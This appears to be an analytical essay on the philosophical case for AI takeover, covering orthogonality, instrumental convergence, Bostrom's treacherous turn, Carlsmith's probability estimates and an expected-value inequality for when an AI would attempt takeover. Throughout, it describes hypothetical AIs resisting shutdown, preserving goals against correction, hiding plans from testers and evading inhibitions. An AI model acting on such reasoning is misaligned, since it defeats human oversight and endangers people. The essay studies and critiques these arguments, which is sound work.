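# What a case for AI takeover must assume besides orthogonality and instrumental convergence

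## The classic argument and the gap in it

An AI takeover is a hypothetical event in which one or more AI systems gain lasting control of the world that humans cannot reverse. Computer scientists and philosophers have argued since the 2000s that advanced AI could lead to such an event. The best-known version of their argument rests on two claims about intelligent agents. The first, the orthogonality thesis, is that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal, including a worthless one. The second, the instrumental convergence thesis, is that many intelligent agents are likely to pursue certain intermediate goals, such as survival and resources, because these are useful for a wide range of final goals.

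Together, orthogonality and instrumental convergence make an AI takeover conceivable, but they do not imply that an AI would attempt one, that it would succeed, or that people would be worse off afterwards. Those conclusions need further assumptions, which proponents of the classic argument make, sometimes openly and sometimes only in passing.

### Terms

A final goal is something an agent wants for its own sake. An instrumental goal is something it wants because it helps to get something else, as most people want money. Saying that an AI "wants" something doesn't imply that it has feelings. The worry about takeover depends on systems that have goals of some kind and are very good at the tasks that bring power. It does not depend on conscious machines or humanlike desires, as Bales, D'Alessandro and Kirk-Giannini (2024) point out in their review of the arguments for catastrophic risk from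 AI.

Power is the ability to bring about what one wants, whatever that is. Tarsney (2025) observes in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* that the early papers on instrumental convergence hardly use the word. But survival, resources, information and greater intelligence all add to an agent's power, and later authors have mostly grouped them under that term.

An AI is misaligned if it has goals that its designers did not intend or that are undesirable from a human point of view. Misalignment comes in degrees, and a small amount is probably unavoidable. In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, Thorstad (2026) imagines a system that places slightly too much value on people drinking green tea. That system is misaligned by definition, but nobody has a reason to fear it. We therefore can't infer much from the fact that an AI will be misaligned unless we also know how badly.

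### The two theses

*The Basic AI Drives* (Omohundro, 2008) argues that, unless its builders took great care, a sufficiently advanced robot whose only goal was to win at chess would resist attempts to switch it off, copy itself and acquire resources. Omohundro uses the word "drives" for tendencies "which will be present unless explicitly counteracted", and he expects them in advanced systems of any design. He also argues that goal-seeking systems would try to improve themselves and to protect their utility functions (the measures by which they rank outcomes) from modification.

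Omohundro (2016) later simplified the argument in *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence*. A robot whose goal is to play good chess can't play once it is turned off, so it should try to stay on. He reported that his nine-year-old nephew could follow this and explain it to friends, while adults at his lectures stood up, red in the face, to object. The logic is easy to follow, partly because the example assumes that the robot cares only about chess and that resisting shutdown has no downside for it.

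The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the argument its standard form. *The Superintelligent Will* (Bostrom, 2012) states the orthogonality thesis as follows: "Intelligence and final goals are orthogonal axes along which possible agents can freely vary." By intelligence he means skill at prediction, planning and fitting means to ends, not wisdom. His examples of possible final goals are counting the grains of sand on the island of Boracay, calculating the digits of pi forever, and maximising the number of paperclips. He allows some exceptions. A very unintelligent system may be unable to hold a very complicated goal, and an intelligent one that urgently wants to be unintelligent may not stay intelligent. He takes no side on whether morality is objective. Even if there are moral facts that would motivate any fully rational being, a machine might be excellent at planning and still lack the faculty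 needed to grasp them.

In his instrumental convergence thesis, Bostrom claims that attaining certain things would raise an agent's chances of achieving its goal "for a wide range of final goals and a wide range of situations". He says this implies that many intelligent agents are likely to pursue those things. He discusses five of them: staying in existence, keeping one's present final goals, becoming smarter, improving technology, and acquiring resources.

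The paperclip maximiser, which Tarsney traces to a 2003 paper by Bostrom, became the stock illustration. Suppose an AI's one final goal is that there be as many paperclips as possible over the whole future. It can make more if it stays in operation, so it has a reason to avoid being shut down. There would be fewer if someone changed its goal to minimising paperclips, so it has a reason to prevent the change. Better reasoning and better machinery would both raise output, and more matter and energy would always be useful as raw material. Humans are relevant to the goal because they might try to stop the AI, and because they and the things they live on are made of matter it could use.

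The machine in this story is indifferent to people, not hostile to them. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, among the argument's most pessimistic defenders, also attribute the danger to indifference in *Instrumental Convergence*, a page of the online supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*.

### The third support in Bostrom's book

In the chapter of *Superintelligence* that asks whether doom is the default outcome, Bostrom (2014) builds the case for catastrophe from three starting points, not just the two theses. The first is that the earliest superintelligence might gain a decisive strategic advantage, meaning a lead over everyone else, in technology and other respects, big enough for "complete world domination". An AI with that lead could form what he calls a singleton, a world order with a single decision-making agency at the top, and its goals would then determine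 what happens to everyone else.

A separate argument about speed supports this premise. Bostrom looked at six technologies that the superpowers regarded as strategically important, including the fission bomb and the intercontinental missile, and found that the leader was between about one month and about five years ahead of its nearest rival. If an AI project went from roughly human ability to far beyond it within days or weeks, it would probably finish before the runner-up had begun. A slower climb might also leave one project far enough ahead. In one of his examples, an AI takes nine months to reach the point where it contributes more to its own improvement than everyone else combined, and three more months to reach strong superintelligence. A project with a six-month lead would then reach strong superintelligence while its rival was still three months short of the nine-month mark. If the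 climb took decades, he thinks several projects would probably go through it at the same time, and none of them might ever get far enough ahead.

Given that advantage, the first superintelligence may be able to shape the future. Orthogonality implies that its final goal could easily be something no human would care about, and instrumental convergence implies that it would probably have reasons to gather resources without limit. Because humans are made of resources and depend on more of them, Bostrom concludes that the outcome could easily be extinction. An argument map on the website of the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology, *Nick Bostrom's "Superintelligence"*, has the same structure. Alongside the two theses, it includes a "superpower" premise that the AI has the means to bring any resources on Earth, including humans, under its control.

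Bostrom also answers the objection that people would test the AI first. An AI with unfriendly goals and no decisive advantage yet would have good reason to behave well and conceal its plans until nobody could stop it. Bostrom calls the eventual change in its behaviour the treacherous turn. This explains how a dangerous system could pass its tests, but if one applies the argument without limit, no record of good behaviour could ever count as evidence that a system is safe.

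He words his claims carefully throughout ("may", "could easily", "would likely"), claims only that catastrophe is a plausible default outcome, and admits that some points are unresolved.

### Where the steps are missing

Orthogonality is a claim about which agents could exist. Bostrom says in a footnote that nearly any pairing of intelligence and goal is logically possible, but that this implies nothing about how easy it would be in practice to give a superintelligence a particular goal. Developers choose an AI's data, tasks and rewards, and customers pay for systems that do more or less what they ask, so an AI's goals are not drawn at random from all possible goals. Bales and colleagues, following the AI researcher Ben Goertzel, note that safety depends on the goals future systems actually get, which are constrained by human intentions, technical limits and training methods. If those constraints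 pushed towards harmless goals, orthogonality would be true but irrelevant. They make the same objection to the critic J. Dmitri Gallow, whose doubts about instrumental convergence also assume an AI with randomly sampled desires.

Bostrom thinks it is probably technically easier to build a superintelligence that cares only about the digits of pi than one that cares about human welfare. Yudkowsky and Soares, in the same supplement, hold that current methods can produce an enormous variety of final goals, which researchers struggle to predict or shape. Either claim, if true, would greatly strengthen the case for takeover. But both are claims about engineering, and orthogonality supports them only by removing the objection that a sufficiently clever machine would have to be good.

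Thorstad argues that instrumental convergence is weak at the word "implying", where it moves from the claim that power would help an agent to the claim that the agent will pursue it. He writes that money would help him with many of his goals, yet he would not rob a bank tomorrow even if he could get away with it, because he also values other people's welfare, fairness and the rule of law. The pursuit of power also comes in degrees. Nearly everyone pursues a salary, but far fewer people would pursue wealth by robbery, and hardly anyone seeks permanent control over humanity. A case for takeover needs agents that would seek that kind of control.

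A defender can fairly answer that an AI might lack Thorstad's scruples, since orthogonality allows for that. But the bank example shows that the absence of scruples is a premise that has to be argued for.

Bostrom himself notes that acquiring resources can have drawbacks. He writes that it may not be worthwhile for agents that cannot do it easily, or for agents that compete with others of similar power. An AI that wants just 32 paperclips could go on acquiring resources forever to recheck its count, but only if doing so has no relevant downside and no better action is available. At the end of the 2012 paper, Bostrom describes an AI that wants digits of pi. It cooperates with humans as long as cooperation yields the most digits, and turns against them once it expects more digits from destroying the human species. For this to happen, most of the premises missing from the classic argument must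 hold: the AI must have compared the two options, care about little besides digits, have a fair chance of winning, and have no peaceful option that would yield as many digits.

An AI that wants power at humanity's expense may fail to get it, so the book's argument also needs the decisive strategic advantage. It also needs a reason to think a takeover would be a disaster. Tarsney separates several, each of which could hold without the others: the loss of human control might be catastrophic in itself, the AI might go on to achieve a final goal that is catastrophic for people, such as turning the solar system into paperclips, or its best means of gaining power might be to kill or enslave people.

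None of this refutes Bostrom, who drew a weaker conclusion from the two theses than many of his readers have. He repeatedly says that we "cannot blithely assume" that a superintelligence will share human values or leave human interests alone. Tarsney's reconstruction is similarly cautious. If agents with most possible goals tend to pursue power, and if it is hard to be sure before release that training has removed this tendency, then nobody should be extremely confident that a new and very capable agent lacks it. This seems a good reason not to take safety on trust, but it is much weaker than a forecast of takeover. Even sympathetic researchers such as Benson-Tilsen and Soares, in *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals*, called the existing arguments "intuitively compelling" but "primarily philosophical", and looked for a mathematical version.

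### Seven added premises

Four hypothetical paperclip machines show that the gap is real. All four fit both theses, and staying switched on and having more steel are useful to each of them, but none takes over. The first wants as many paperclips as possible by this evening, so it has no use for a plan that takes three years to work. The second wants paperclips forever but will not lie or steal. The third has no scruples but can buy steel for much less than it would cost to fight for it. The fourth is willing to fight but is certain to lose.

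To get from the theses to a catastrophic takeover, then, an argument has to add something like the following.

- Planning premise: the AI makes and carries out plans, understands its situation, and considers takeover among its options.
- Lasting-goals premise: the AI cares about outcomes far enough ahead for a takeover to pay off, and keeps caring about them.
- Serious-misalignment premise: the AI gives human interests so little weight that it would accept humanity's loss of control as a price.
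- Weak-inhibition premise: nothing in the AI's motives reliably rules out the deception, theft or force that a takeover would need.
- Opportunity premise: the AI, or a group of AIs, has a good enough chance of succeeding.
- No-better-alternative premise: attempting takeover serves the AI's goals better than the best peaceful course open to it, such as trade.
- Catastrophic-result premise: the takeover would be a disaster for people or for the value of the future.

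The decisive strategic advantage in Bostrom's book is a strong form of the opportunity premise. It also bears on the no-better-alternative premise, because an AI that could take everything at little risk has less to gain from trade. No lead over rivals can settle the other premises, which concern what AI systems turn out to want and what their success would mean for people. The next question is how much support each of the seven premises has.

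## Analysis of the argument: the premises it needs

Joe Carlsmith, a researcher at the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, wrote out a fuller version of the argument in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021). He assigns a probability to each of its six steps, so readers can see which steps he doubts most and substitute their own numbers. The report concerns AI systems, called "strategic planners" here, that outperform the best humans at some tasks that bring power, such as scientific research, engineering, military strategy or persuasion. These systems also make and carry out plans, and they understand the world well enough to see how power over people would help those plans.

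### Six steps and their probabilities

Carlsmith estimated how likely each step was by 2070, supposing that all the earlier steps had come true.

1. It becomes possible and affordable to build strategic planners: 65%.
2. There are strong incentives to build them: 80%.
3. It is much harder to build strategic planners that would not seek power in unintended ways once deployed than to build ones that would, but that still look attractive to deploy: 40%.
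4. Some deployed systems seek power in unintended ways and together cause more than a trillion dollars of damage: 65%.
5. The problem grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power: 40%.
6. That loss is an existential catastrophe, meaning roughly that it drastically reduces how good the future could be: 95%.

Multiplying the six gives 0.65 × 0.80 × 0.40 × 0.65 × 0.40 × 0.95, which is about 0.051, or roughly 5%.

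The two 40% figures lower the total the most. At step 3, Carlsmith expected it to be very hard to build a strategic planner with no tendency at all to seek power in unintended ways. But a developer needs only a system that behaves well in the situations it will actually meet, given its limits and whatever monitoring surrounds it. He also expected ordinary testing to reveal many problems in advance unless the AI was actively hiding them, and he wasn't sure how common such deception would be. At step 5, his doubt came from the gap between a trillion dollars of damage, which he compared to about six Hurricane Katrinas, and the end of human control. Governments and companies could respond to earlier disasters with recalls, new laws or bans, though he thought it far from certain that they would respond well enough.

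His estimates were rough. Using low and high estimates for each step gave totals from about 0.1% to about 40%, and his own central estimate moved between 1% and 10% depending on his mood. Long chains of premises can also mislead. People hesitate to give any single step a very high probability, so adding steps tends to lower the total, and the conclusion could come true even if one of the steps failed. As a check, he tried a version with only three steps, at 65%, 35% and 20%, and again got about 5%. This was a weak check, since he admits he was by then used to thinking in terms of the six.

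In May 2022, Carlsmith added a note that his estimate had risen to more than 10%. That figure and his earlier one are now mostly of historical interest, since he gave them before AI agents were in wide use. By February 2025, in the second essay of his series *How do we solve the alignment problem?*, he thought existing AI agents already planned, acted on their plans and pursued outcomes, at least in weak forms.

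The argument's structure has held up better than its probability estimates. Step 1 includes the planning premise, step 5 is close to the opportunity premise, and step 6 is the catastrophic-result premise. Step 2 explains why developers would build such systems. Steps 3 and 4, which rely on instrumental convergence, cover nearly everything about what the AI wants and whether it would act on it. Giving both of these steps a probability of 100% and keeping the other four estimates would raise the final figure from 5% to about 20%.

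### From useful power to catastrophic pursuit

Thorstad criticizes steps 3 and 4. He distinguishes and names two claims in Bostrom's thesis, and adds a third that the case for catastrophe needs.

- Goal realization: power would raise an agent's chances of achieving its final goal, for a wide range of goals and situations.
- Goal pursuit: a wide range of intelligent agents are likely to pursue power.
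- Catastrophic goal pursuit: a wide range of intelligent agents are likely to pursue power to such a degree that, if they succeeded, humanity would permanently and catastrophically lose control.

Thorstad's bank example shows how much these claims differ. Goal realization is true of him, because money would help with many of his goals. Goal pursuit is true of him only in a mild form, since he wants his salary but wouldn't rob a bank. Catastrophic goal pursuit is false of him, and it would be false of most bank robbers, who want money badly enough to steal it but have no interest in ruling the world.

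There is a gap between the first two claims because agents usually have more than one goal. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) makes the same point about AIs that resist being switched off, since staying on may serve one of an agent's goals without serving its goals taken together. According to *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026), convergence scenarios tend to involve a single overriding goal that fixes all the others, whereas an agent with many values has to make trade-offs. That description of convergence scenarios fits the paperclip maximiser. But power might help with nearly all of an agent's goals, so having many goals is a protection only if at least one of them counts heavily enough against taking power.

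Sharadin, in *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence*, argues that Bostrom's argument depends on what it means to "promote" a goal. If it means making the goal's achievement more likely, then it matters which alternative we compare against. Stealing a boat makes someone more likely to cross a lake than sitting on the shore does, but perhaps less likely than buying a ferry ticket. Power looks useful for almost any goal if the alternative is to do nothing, but an agent deciding what to do has to compare seeking power with the best other thing it could do.

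Carlsmith has answered critics of this kind that how hard people try for power depends on how much effort and risk it takes. Few people devote their lives to founding a billion-dollar company, but most would cross the street to pick up a billion-dollar cheque. This seems right, but it doesn't explain Thorstad's refusal to rob the bank, since he says he would refuse even if he could get away with it. An AI might likewise hold back from taking power because the attempt is risky or because it objects to what the attempt involves. The distinction matters a great deal for safety, because the attempt becomes less risky as an AI becomes more capable, but the AI's objections need not weaken.

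### Planning

Carlsmith partly agrees with the critics. He wrote in the February 2025 essay that he had left instrumental convergence "too amorphous" in some of his earlier work. The essay restates an account from *A framework for thinking about AI power-seeking* (2024), which divides the requirements for a deliberate takeover into the AI's capacities, the structure of its goals, and its incentives.

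The planning premise covers the capacities an AI would need, and these go beyond an ability to plan. A language model (an AI trained to produce text) might write a decent business plan on request without choosing its words for their predicted effects. In the dangerous case, planning has to drive the AI's actions. The AI also has to stick to its plan, unlike someone who resolves to go to the gym every day and gives up after a week. Finally, it has to come up with takeover as a possible plan, which requires a fairly accurate picture of the world and of its own position in it.

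The main reason to expect these capacities is that people will pay for them. An AI that can run a company, or finish a week-long coding project without help, has to plan, act on its plans and keep going. Carlsmith thinks AI development is heading by default toward agents of this kind, or something close to them. He adds that some of these capacities could appear without anyone intending them, even in a model trained only to predict the next piece of text.

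He is less confident that takeover will be among the options an AI considers. An AI could know that takeover is possible and never consider it, much as most employees never seriously consider robbing their employer. Developers may be able to encourage this by training the AI away from such plans or by filtering them out before the AI evaluates them. It is harder to say whether this habit would last in an AI that was much better than its developers at finding plans and that met problems its usual plans didn't solve.

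Agents also differ in how consistently they stick to a plan. An agent that settles conflicts among its values by compromise, or partly at random, might begin a takeover and then abandon it. This is not a reliable safeguard, because whatever makes an agent abandon a takeover would presumably make it abandon a five-year business plan too, and developers will be trying to fix that. A takeover might still require more consistency than most paid work does. If so, there could be a period when AIs are coherent enough to be very useful but not coherent enough to carry out a takeover.

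### Goals that last

The lasting-goals premise is that the AI cares about outcomes far enough in the future for a takeover to help achieve them, and that it keeps caring about them until the takeover has that effect.

How far ahead an AI must look for power to be worth seeking depends on how quickly it could gain power and use it. An AI with ten minutes to finish a coding task might do better with a lot of stolen computing power, but it may not have time to steal any. Carlsmith expects most large-scale attempts to gain power to take a fair amount of patience, and the dangerous agents he has in mind have horizons of more than about a month. People do want AIs to work on that scale, for example to help a company grow over five years or to manage a retirement portfolio. But he sees no strong commercial case for AIs that care about the whole of the future, and he thinks many useful tasks are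 too short to make large-scale power worth pursuing. That counts against the paperclip story, in which the AI never stops caring about paperclips.

A customer who asks for the most profit within a year would still like to hear about a plan that makes three times as much in thirteen months, so a strict deadline isn't quite what customers want. The AI could report such a plan without acting on it, but to find it, the AI would have to consider what happens after the deadline. An AI can also acquire long-term goals by accident. If it learns to avoid harm, and its idea of harm includes harm in the distant future, then one of its goals has no deadline, whatever the developers intended.

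Bostrom thinks that an AI would go on caring about its goal because keeping the goal helps to achieve it. *Computational Goals, Values and Decision-Making* (2020) makes a strong version of this claim, that an agent trying to maximise something will never choose an action that it expects to change what it maximises.

Southan, Ward and Semler (2025), in *A timing problem for instrumental convergence*, deny that rationality requires an agent to preserve its goals. They distinguish means-rationality, which is taking suitable means to one's ends, from ends-rationality, which is choosing one's ends for good reasons. Instrumental convergence appeals only to means-rationality. They argue that an agent that abandons a goal never fails to take a required means to a goal it has, because it does what the goal requires until the change and no longer has the goal afterward.

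A critic in an online discussion of the paper simplified one of its examples. Marian wants to paint a wall blue, which will take two days. She knows that unless she presses a "goal preserve" button on the first day, she will lose this goal overnight and never finish. She paints on the first day but doesn't press the button. On the second day she no longer wants a blue wall, so she doesn't paint. According to the paper, she is never irrational. The critic replies that she is irrational when she decides not to press the button, because at that moment she wants the wall to be blue, can see that it won't be unless she keeps the goal, and still chooses to let the goal go.

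The authors anticipated this reply. They accept that it is normally irrational for an agent to ensure that she will later lack the means to her goal, but they make an exception when the means is having the goal, since the failure then happens only after she has stopped having it. The critic answers that an agent is irrational for failing to take the necessary means, whether or not she ends up failing at a goal she still has.

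Part of the disagreement is about how an agent scores the future. Suppose a machine whose goal is to make paperclips can make 10 items a day for 100 days. It makes 1,000 paperclips if it keeps that goal, or 10 paperclips and 990 cakes if its goal changes to making cakes after the first day. A machine that judges the whole future by its present goal compares 1,000 paperclips with 10 and keeps the goal. If it instead judges each day by the goal it has that day, it scores 1,000 either way and has no reason to avoid switching. It would then do best to adopt a goal that was extremely easy to satisfy, and one of the paper's critics finds this a strange way to build an agent.

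Southan replied to the critics that the paper doesn't depend on short-sighted agents, and that the disagreement may be over what it means to have a goal. He defines a goal as an end that an agent intends to bring about. If that is all a goal is, dropping it leaves nothing unsatisfied. His critics mean something more like a desire, which steers the agent towards whatever it expects to bring about the desired outcome, including keeping the goal. The critics seem right about agents that maximise an outcome over time, the kind that Bostrom and Omohundro mostly describe. Gallow, in *Instrumental Divergence*, also finds that instrumental rationality favours preserving one's desires, even when those desires are picked at random. But a capable AI might not be this kind of agent.

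The case for takeover can hold either way. Southan and his co-authors argue only that it wouldn't be instrumentally irrational for AIs to give up their goals, not that AIs will do so. Southan finds it plausible that AIs could keep their goals for other reasons, such as having self-protecting preferences. An AI might also be unable to rewrite its goals at all. The goal only has to last as long as the takeover does, for whatever reason. If the paper is right, a defender of the case can't get that reason from rationality alone and has to find it in how developers build the AI.

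### The decision to attempt a takeover

An AI that can plan and cares about the distant future still has to decide whether takeover is its best option. Carlsmith compares this decision to that of an employee considering hacking her company's payment system to steal money. Her choice depends on what she could do with the money, how she feels about hacking and stealing, how likely she is to succeed, what happens if the company catches her, and how good her life will be if she keeps her job.

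Carlsmith sets out these factors in words and diagrams. They can also go into an inequality. Suppose that the AI ranks its options by expected value, the value of each possible outcome weighted by its probability. It then has reason to attempt a takeover only if

pS + (1 − p)F − C > B

Here p is the probability that the attempt succeeds, and the other terms are values by the AI's own standards: S is the value of success, F is the value of failure, C is the value it loses by overriding its inhibitions along the way, and B is the value of its best peaceful alternative. If the AI cares about people, their loss of control makes S lower, and how little it would have to care for this to change its decision is a question about its goals. S is also lower if the fighting would destroy much of what the AI hoped to gain, or if it would have to share the gains with other AIs that want different things.

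Suppose S is 100, F is 0, C is 10 and B is 40. With a 40% chance of success, the attempt is worth 40 − 10 = 30, less than the 40 that the AI can have peacefully. With a 60% chance it is worth 60 − 10 = 50, so the AI goes ahead. To find the point where it changes its mind, collect the terms with p on one side, which gives p(S − F) > B + C − F. Provided that success is better than failure, we can divide by S − F:

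p > (B + C − F) / (S − F)

In the example, the threshold is 50/100, or 50%. Changing one number at a time shows how the premises trade off against one another. All the values are invented.

| Situation | S | F | C | B | Chance of success needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 100 | 0 | 10 | 40 | over 50% |
| Better peaceful option | 100 | 0 | 10 | 70 | over 80% |
| Poor peaceful option | 100 | 0 | 10 | 5 | over 15% |
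| Stronger inhibitions | 100 | 0 | 50 | 40 | over 90% |
| Very strong inhibitions | 100 | 0 | 70 | 40 | never worthwhile |
| Worse consequences of failure | 100 | −100 | 10 | 40 | over 75% |
| Takeover damages the prize | 60 | 0 | 10 | 40 | over 83% |

Improving the AI's peaceful prospects raises the threshold exactly as much as strengthening its inhibitions by the same amount. Either change can rule out an attempt altogether by making B + C at least as large as S. Making failure worse can't do that while S is greater than B + C. The threshold climbs towards 100% as F falls, but an AI certain of success has no reason to care about F. Threats are therefore a poor defence against the most capable systems, and Carlsmith also advises great caution about using punishment as a safety tool.

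Even an AI that isn't powerful could fall in the row with the poor peaceful option, if it expects its developers to replace it soon with a system that has other goals. Its peaceful future would then be worth little to it, so it might gamble on a takeover that would probably fail.

Developers can work on both sides of the comparison. Carlsmith distinguishes motivation control, which shapes how the AI evaluates its options, from option control, which shapes the options themselves. Training an AI to object to deception raises C, while monitoring its actions lowers p. He thinks people concerned about AI risk have focused too much on the extremes, where safety depends entirely on the AI's values or entirely on its options. Societies use both approaches to manage crime, by making it difficult and by teaching children that it is wrong.

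The inequality treats success as all or nothing, though an AI could also seek a smaller amount of power. The p that guides the decision is the AI's own estimate, so an overconfident AI might attempt a takeover that it had no real chance of completing. The inequality also counts every objection as a cost that a large enough prize could outweigh, which makes it hard to represent an absolute refusal, such as a refusal to kill. And an AI may not decide by expected value at all. Carlsmith grants that AIs can behave irrationally, as people do, and that philosophers disagree about what rationality is. But unless power-seeking makes sense for an AI by some calculation like the inequality, there is much less reason to expect many different AIs to converge on it.

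### When takeover is easy

Most of the terms drop out if the AI can take over the world with near certainty and in many different ways. With p close to 1, failure hardly matters, and the condition becomes S − C > B. With many routes available, the AI can probably find one that conflicts with few of its inhibitions, so C becomes small too. This leaves S > B, which holds if the AI even very slightly prefers the world after a takeover to the best it can do without one.

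In an example from Bostrom's book, the preference for takeover is about as slight as it could be. An AI with the task of making at least one paperclip takes over the world to be surer that it has succeeded. Let the value of an outcome be the probability that at least one paperclip exists, and suppose the AI is 99.9% sure that it has made one and that ruling the world would let it become 99.99% sure. Then B is 0.999 and S is 0.9999. If takeover has no downside and is certain to work, the gain of 0.0009 is enough to justify it.

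Suppose that people would respond to a failed attempt by destroying both the machine and its paperclip, so that F is 0. With the other numbers unchanged, an AI with no inhibitions would then need a chance of success above 0.999/0.9999, or about 99.91%. Even if success were certain, an inhibition worth 0.0009 on the same scale would be enough to stop it. An AI with such a modest goal is therefore dangerous only if it is almost certain to succeed and has almost no inhibitions.

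Carlsmith points out that a takeover could be very likely to succeed even if the AI had few ways to carry it out. High odds of success remove the fear of failure as a reason to hold back, but the AI may also need a variety of routes to find one that its inhibitions don't rule out. If its only plan was very likely to work but required mass killing, it would still have to be willing to kill. Carlsmith expects high odds and a variety of routes to go together in most cases, since an AI that can overcome many kinds of obstacle probably has many routes available.

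People disagree about how easily an AI could get around its inhibitions. Pessimists think a very clever AI with a rule against lying or killing would just find plans that don't count as lying or killing by its own internal definitions. An AI with a rule against killing might also design a successor without one. Developers can't solve this by adding more and more prohibitions, because an AI with too many wouldn't be much use. Carlsmith agrees that a single rule may fail in this way, but he is more hopeful about a list. If developers could reliably give an AI inhibitions against lying, manipulating people, hacking, taking over, and doing anything they wouldn't approve of at the time, it might have few routes to takeover left. This doesn't establish that current training methods reliably produce such inhibitions.

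### Which AIs count

When takeover is uncertain, or possible only in a few ways, every term in the inequality matters again, and we can no longer conclude that the AI will try to take over just because power would be useful to it. Carlsmith thinks the classic literature neglected these cases because it focused on a single AI with a decisive strategic advantage.

A defender can answer that the literature was right to concentrate on AIs that could take over easily. If AIs go on improving, one will eventually be able to do so, and the fact that weaker AIs stayed peaceful won't be reassuring. Carlsmith finds it "disturbingly plausible" that the first superintelligent agent would have a decisive advantage if capabilities rose very fast, but he doesn't think it obvious. By the time that agent arrived, slightly weaker AIs would already have spent a lot of effort on computer security and on ways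 of monitoring their successors, and rival projects would have powerful AIs of their own. The incentives of weaker AIs therefore matter even if only the strongest could take over, because people who can get honest work out of AIs for which a takeover isn't worth attempting may be better prepared for AIs for which it would be.

But using AIs to restrain other AIs makes people dependent on the restraining AIs, which might join forces against humans or independently stop following instructions. Carlsmith therefore thinks it is much easier to avoid a single all-powerful AI than to avoid what he calls a global vulnerability condition, in which humanity keeps its power only because people actively restrict what AIs can do or because the AIs choose not to take power. He expects AI development to lead to this condition by default.

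A takeover by a group needs premises that a takeover by one AI does not. All the AIs that matter would have to be misaligned. If they act together, they must be able to coordinate, and each must expect its share of the gains to be worth the risk, even though sharing with AIs that have other values leaves each with less. They must also prefer this alliance to one that includes humans. If they act separately, enough of them must turn against humans within the same period, before people notice the first cases and respond. Copies of one model might meet these conditions more easily than unrelated AIs, since whatever is wrong with one copy's goals is probably wrong with the others'. But even copies could come into conflict if each wanted power for itself.

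In 2024, Carlsmith complained that arguments for AI risk tend to pass quickly from goal-directedness to instrumental convergence, and then to the assumption that a takeover attempt would of course be the AI's rational strategy. One reader objected that this is a conclusion, and that finding an argument for it too weak doesn't turn it into an assumption. The reader has a point if an AI can take over with almost no sacrifice or risk and would prefer the result even slightly, because it then follows that takeover is rational. Without those premises it doesn't follow, and anyone who asserts it anyway is assuming that the AI's chances are good, its inhibitions weak and its peaceful options poor.

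## Analysis of goals: must a misaligned AI want something non-human?

People who warn of AI takeover have described the AI's goals in at least three ways, although the paperclip maximiser makes it easy to assume that a dangerous AI would want something no person wants. The goals may be alien, the by-product of a training process that nobody fully understands. They may be nearly the same as ours, but with a small, ruinous error. Or they may be ordinary human goals, such as safety or an end to suffering, held by an agent with far more power than any person has ever had. These claims are often treated as one, although an objection to one may not affect the others.

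### Whether a very intelligent AI would keep a senseless goal

Some philosophers doubt that a very intelligent mind could keep an alien goal. Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, argue that the case for catastrophe uses "intelligence" in two senses. In their reconstruction, the first premise is that superintelligent AI is a realistic prospect and would be out of human control, and the second is the orthogonality thesis. They find the first plausible if "intelligence" means general intelligence, the broad ability that people have but to a greater degree, and the second plausible if it means instrumental intelligence, which is skill at finding means to a given goal. If each premise is true only in its own sense, the argument is invalid.

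Müller and Cannon don't think it helps to use the same sense of "intelligence" in both premises. If both concern general intelligence, a mind that greatly exceeds ours in nearly every domain should be able to think about its goal and give it up, as a person brought up to count grains of sand could. If both concern instrumental intelligence, the AI need not be dangerous. Programs already play chess and Go far better than people, but they threaten nobody because they have no information about anything beyond the board. A Go program would have to understand much more of the world to become dangerous. Müller and Cannon ask why an AI that could work out that it can't win if someone turns it off wouldn't also realise that killing everyone is bad.

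Häggström (2021), in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, replies that instrumental intelligence is enough for both premises. He accepts that a superintelligent AI could reflect on its final goal. To revise that goal, though, it would need a standard for comparing goals, and its only standard would be the goal it started with. A paperclip maximiser would therefore usually keep its goal, as Bostrom also expects. It would change its goal if doing so led to more paperclips. For example, a stronger AI might threaten to destroy the machine and every paperclip it came across, but offer to maintain a heap of a hundred million billion paperclips if the machine made preserving ecosystems its goal instead.

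Häggström thinks the Go machine could consider the idea that killing everyone is bad without accepting it. More intelligence doesn't make an agent more likely to believe a false claim, such as that the moon is made of green cheese. If "bad" means "leads to fewer wins at Go", the claim that killing everyone is bad may be false. If it means "reduces the amount of pleasure in the world", the machine can see that the claim is true but has no reason to care.

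This reply would fail if there were objective moral truths that any sufficiently intelligent agent would discover and then obey. Häggström calls this combination the "Moral Realism Tall Order". He is sceptical of it, but admits that his argument partly assumes it is false. Dung's *Is superintelligence necessarily moral?* cites a 2020 survey of philosophers in which about 65% of specialists in metaethics (the study of what morality is) favoured moral realism. About 41% favoured internalism, whose strong form holds that anyone who sincerely judges that they ought to do something has some motivation to do it.

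Dung argues that even strong internalism wouldn't protect us, because it is a view about what counts as a sincere moral judgement. If an AI gave a perfect explanation of why killing is wrong and then turned everyone into paperclips, an internalist would conclude only that it had never sincerely judged killing to be wrong. An AI that obeyed an objective morality might not be safe either. Häggström cites a case from Bostrom's book in which morality requires maximizing pleasure. Human brains are an inefficient way to produce pleasure, so the AI would have moral reasons to replace them with something more efficient.

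Häggström and Dung seem right that intelligence alone doesn't remove a bad goal. But their reply is strongest for an agent with a single final goal, and it assumes the kind of goal preservation that Southan and his co-authors dispute. An agent with several goals can use some of them to judge the others. The person who gives up counting sand presumably stops because they also care about friends, comfort or doing something useful. So Müller and Cannon's objection is stronger for an AI with mixed motives, some of them moral, than for a paperclip maximiser.

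Dung also offers some practical evidence. Developers can use reinforcement learning (training by reward) to make a system excellent at earning almost any kind of reward, even when that means going round in circles in a video game to collect points. He leaves open whether this would hold for a system that could handle a wide range of difficult real-world tasks.

### Strange drives from training

Yudkowsky and Soares expect training to produce strange goals. Developers repeatedly adjust a modern AI until its behaviour earns a high score, rather than writing goals into it, and many different sets of drives could produce the same behaviour. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares compare this process to natural selection, which favoured people who left descendants without giving them a desire to leave as many as possible. People ended up with other desires, such as a taste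 for particular foods, and technologies like condoms and ice cream later made it obvious that these desires didn't match what selection had favoured. Yudkowsky and Soares think a superintelligent AI would constantly be in situations unlike its training, partly because it would have many more options.

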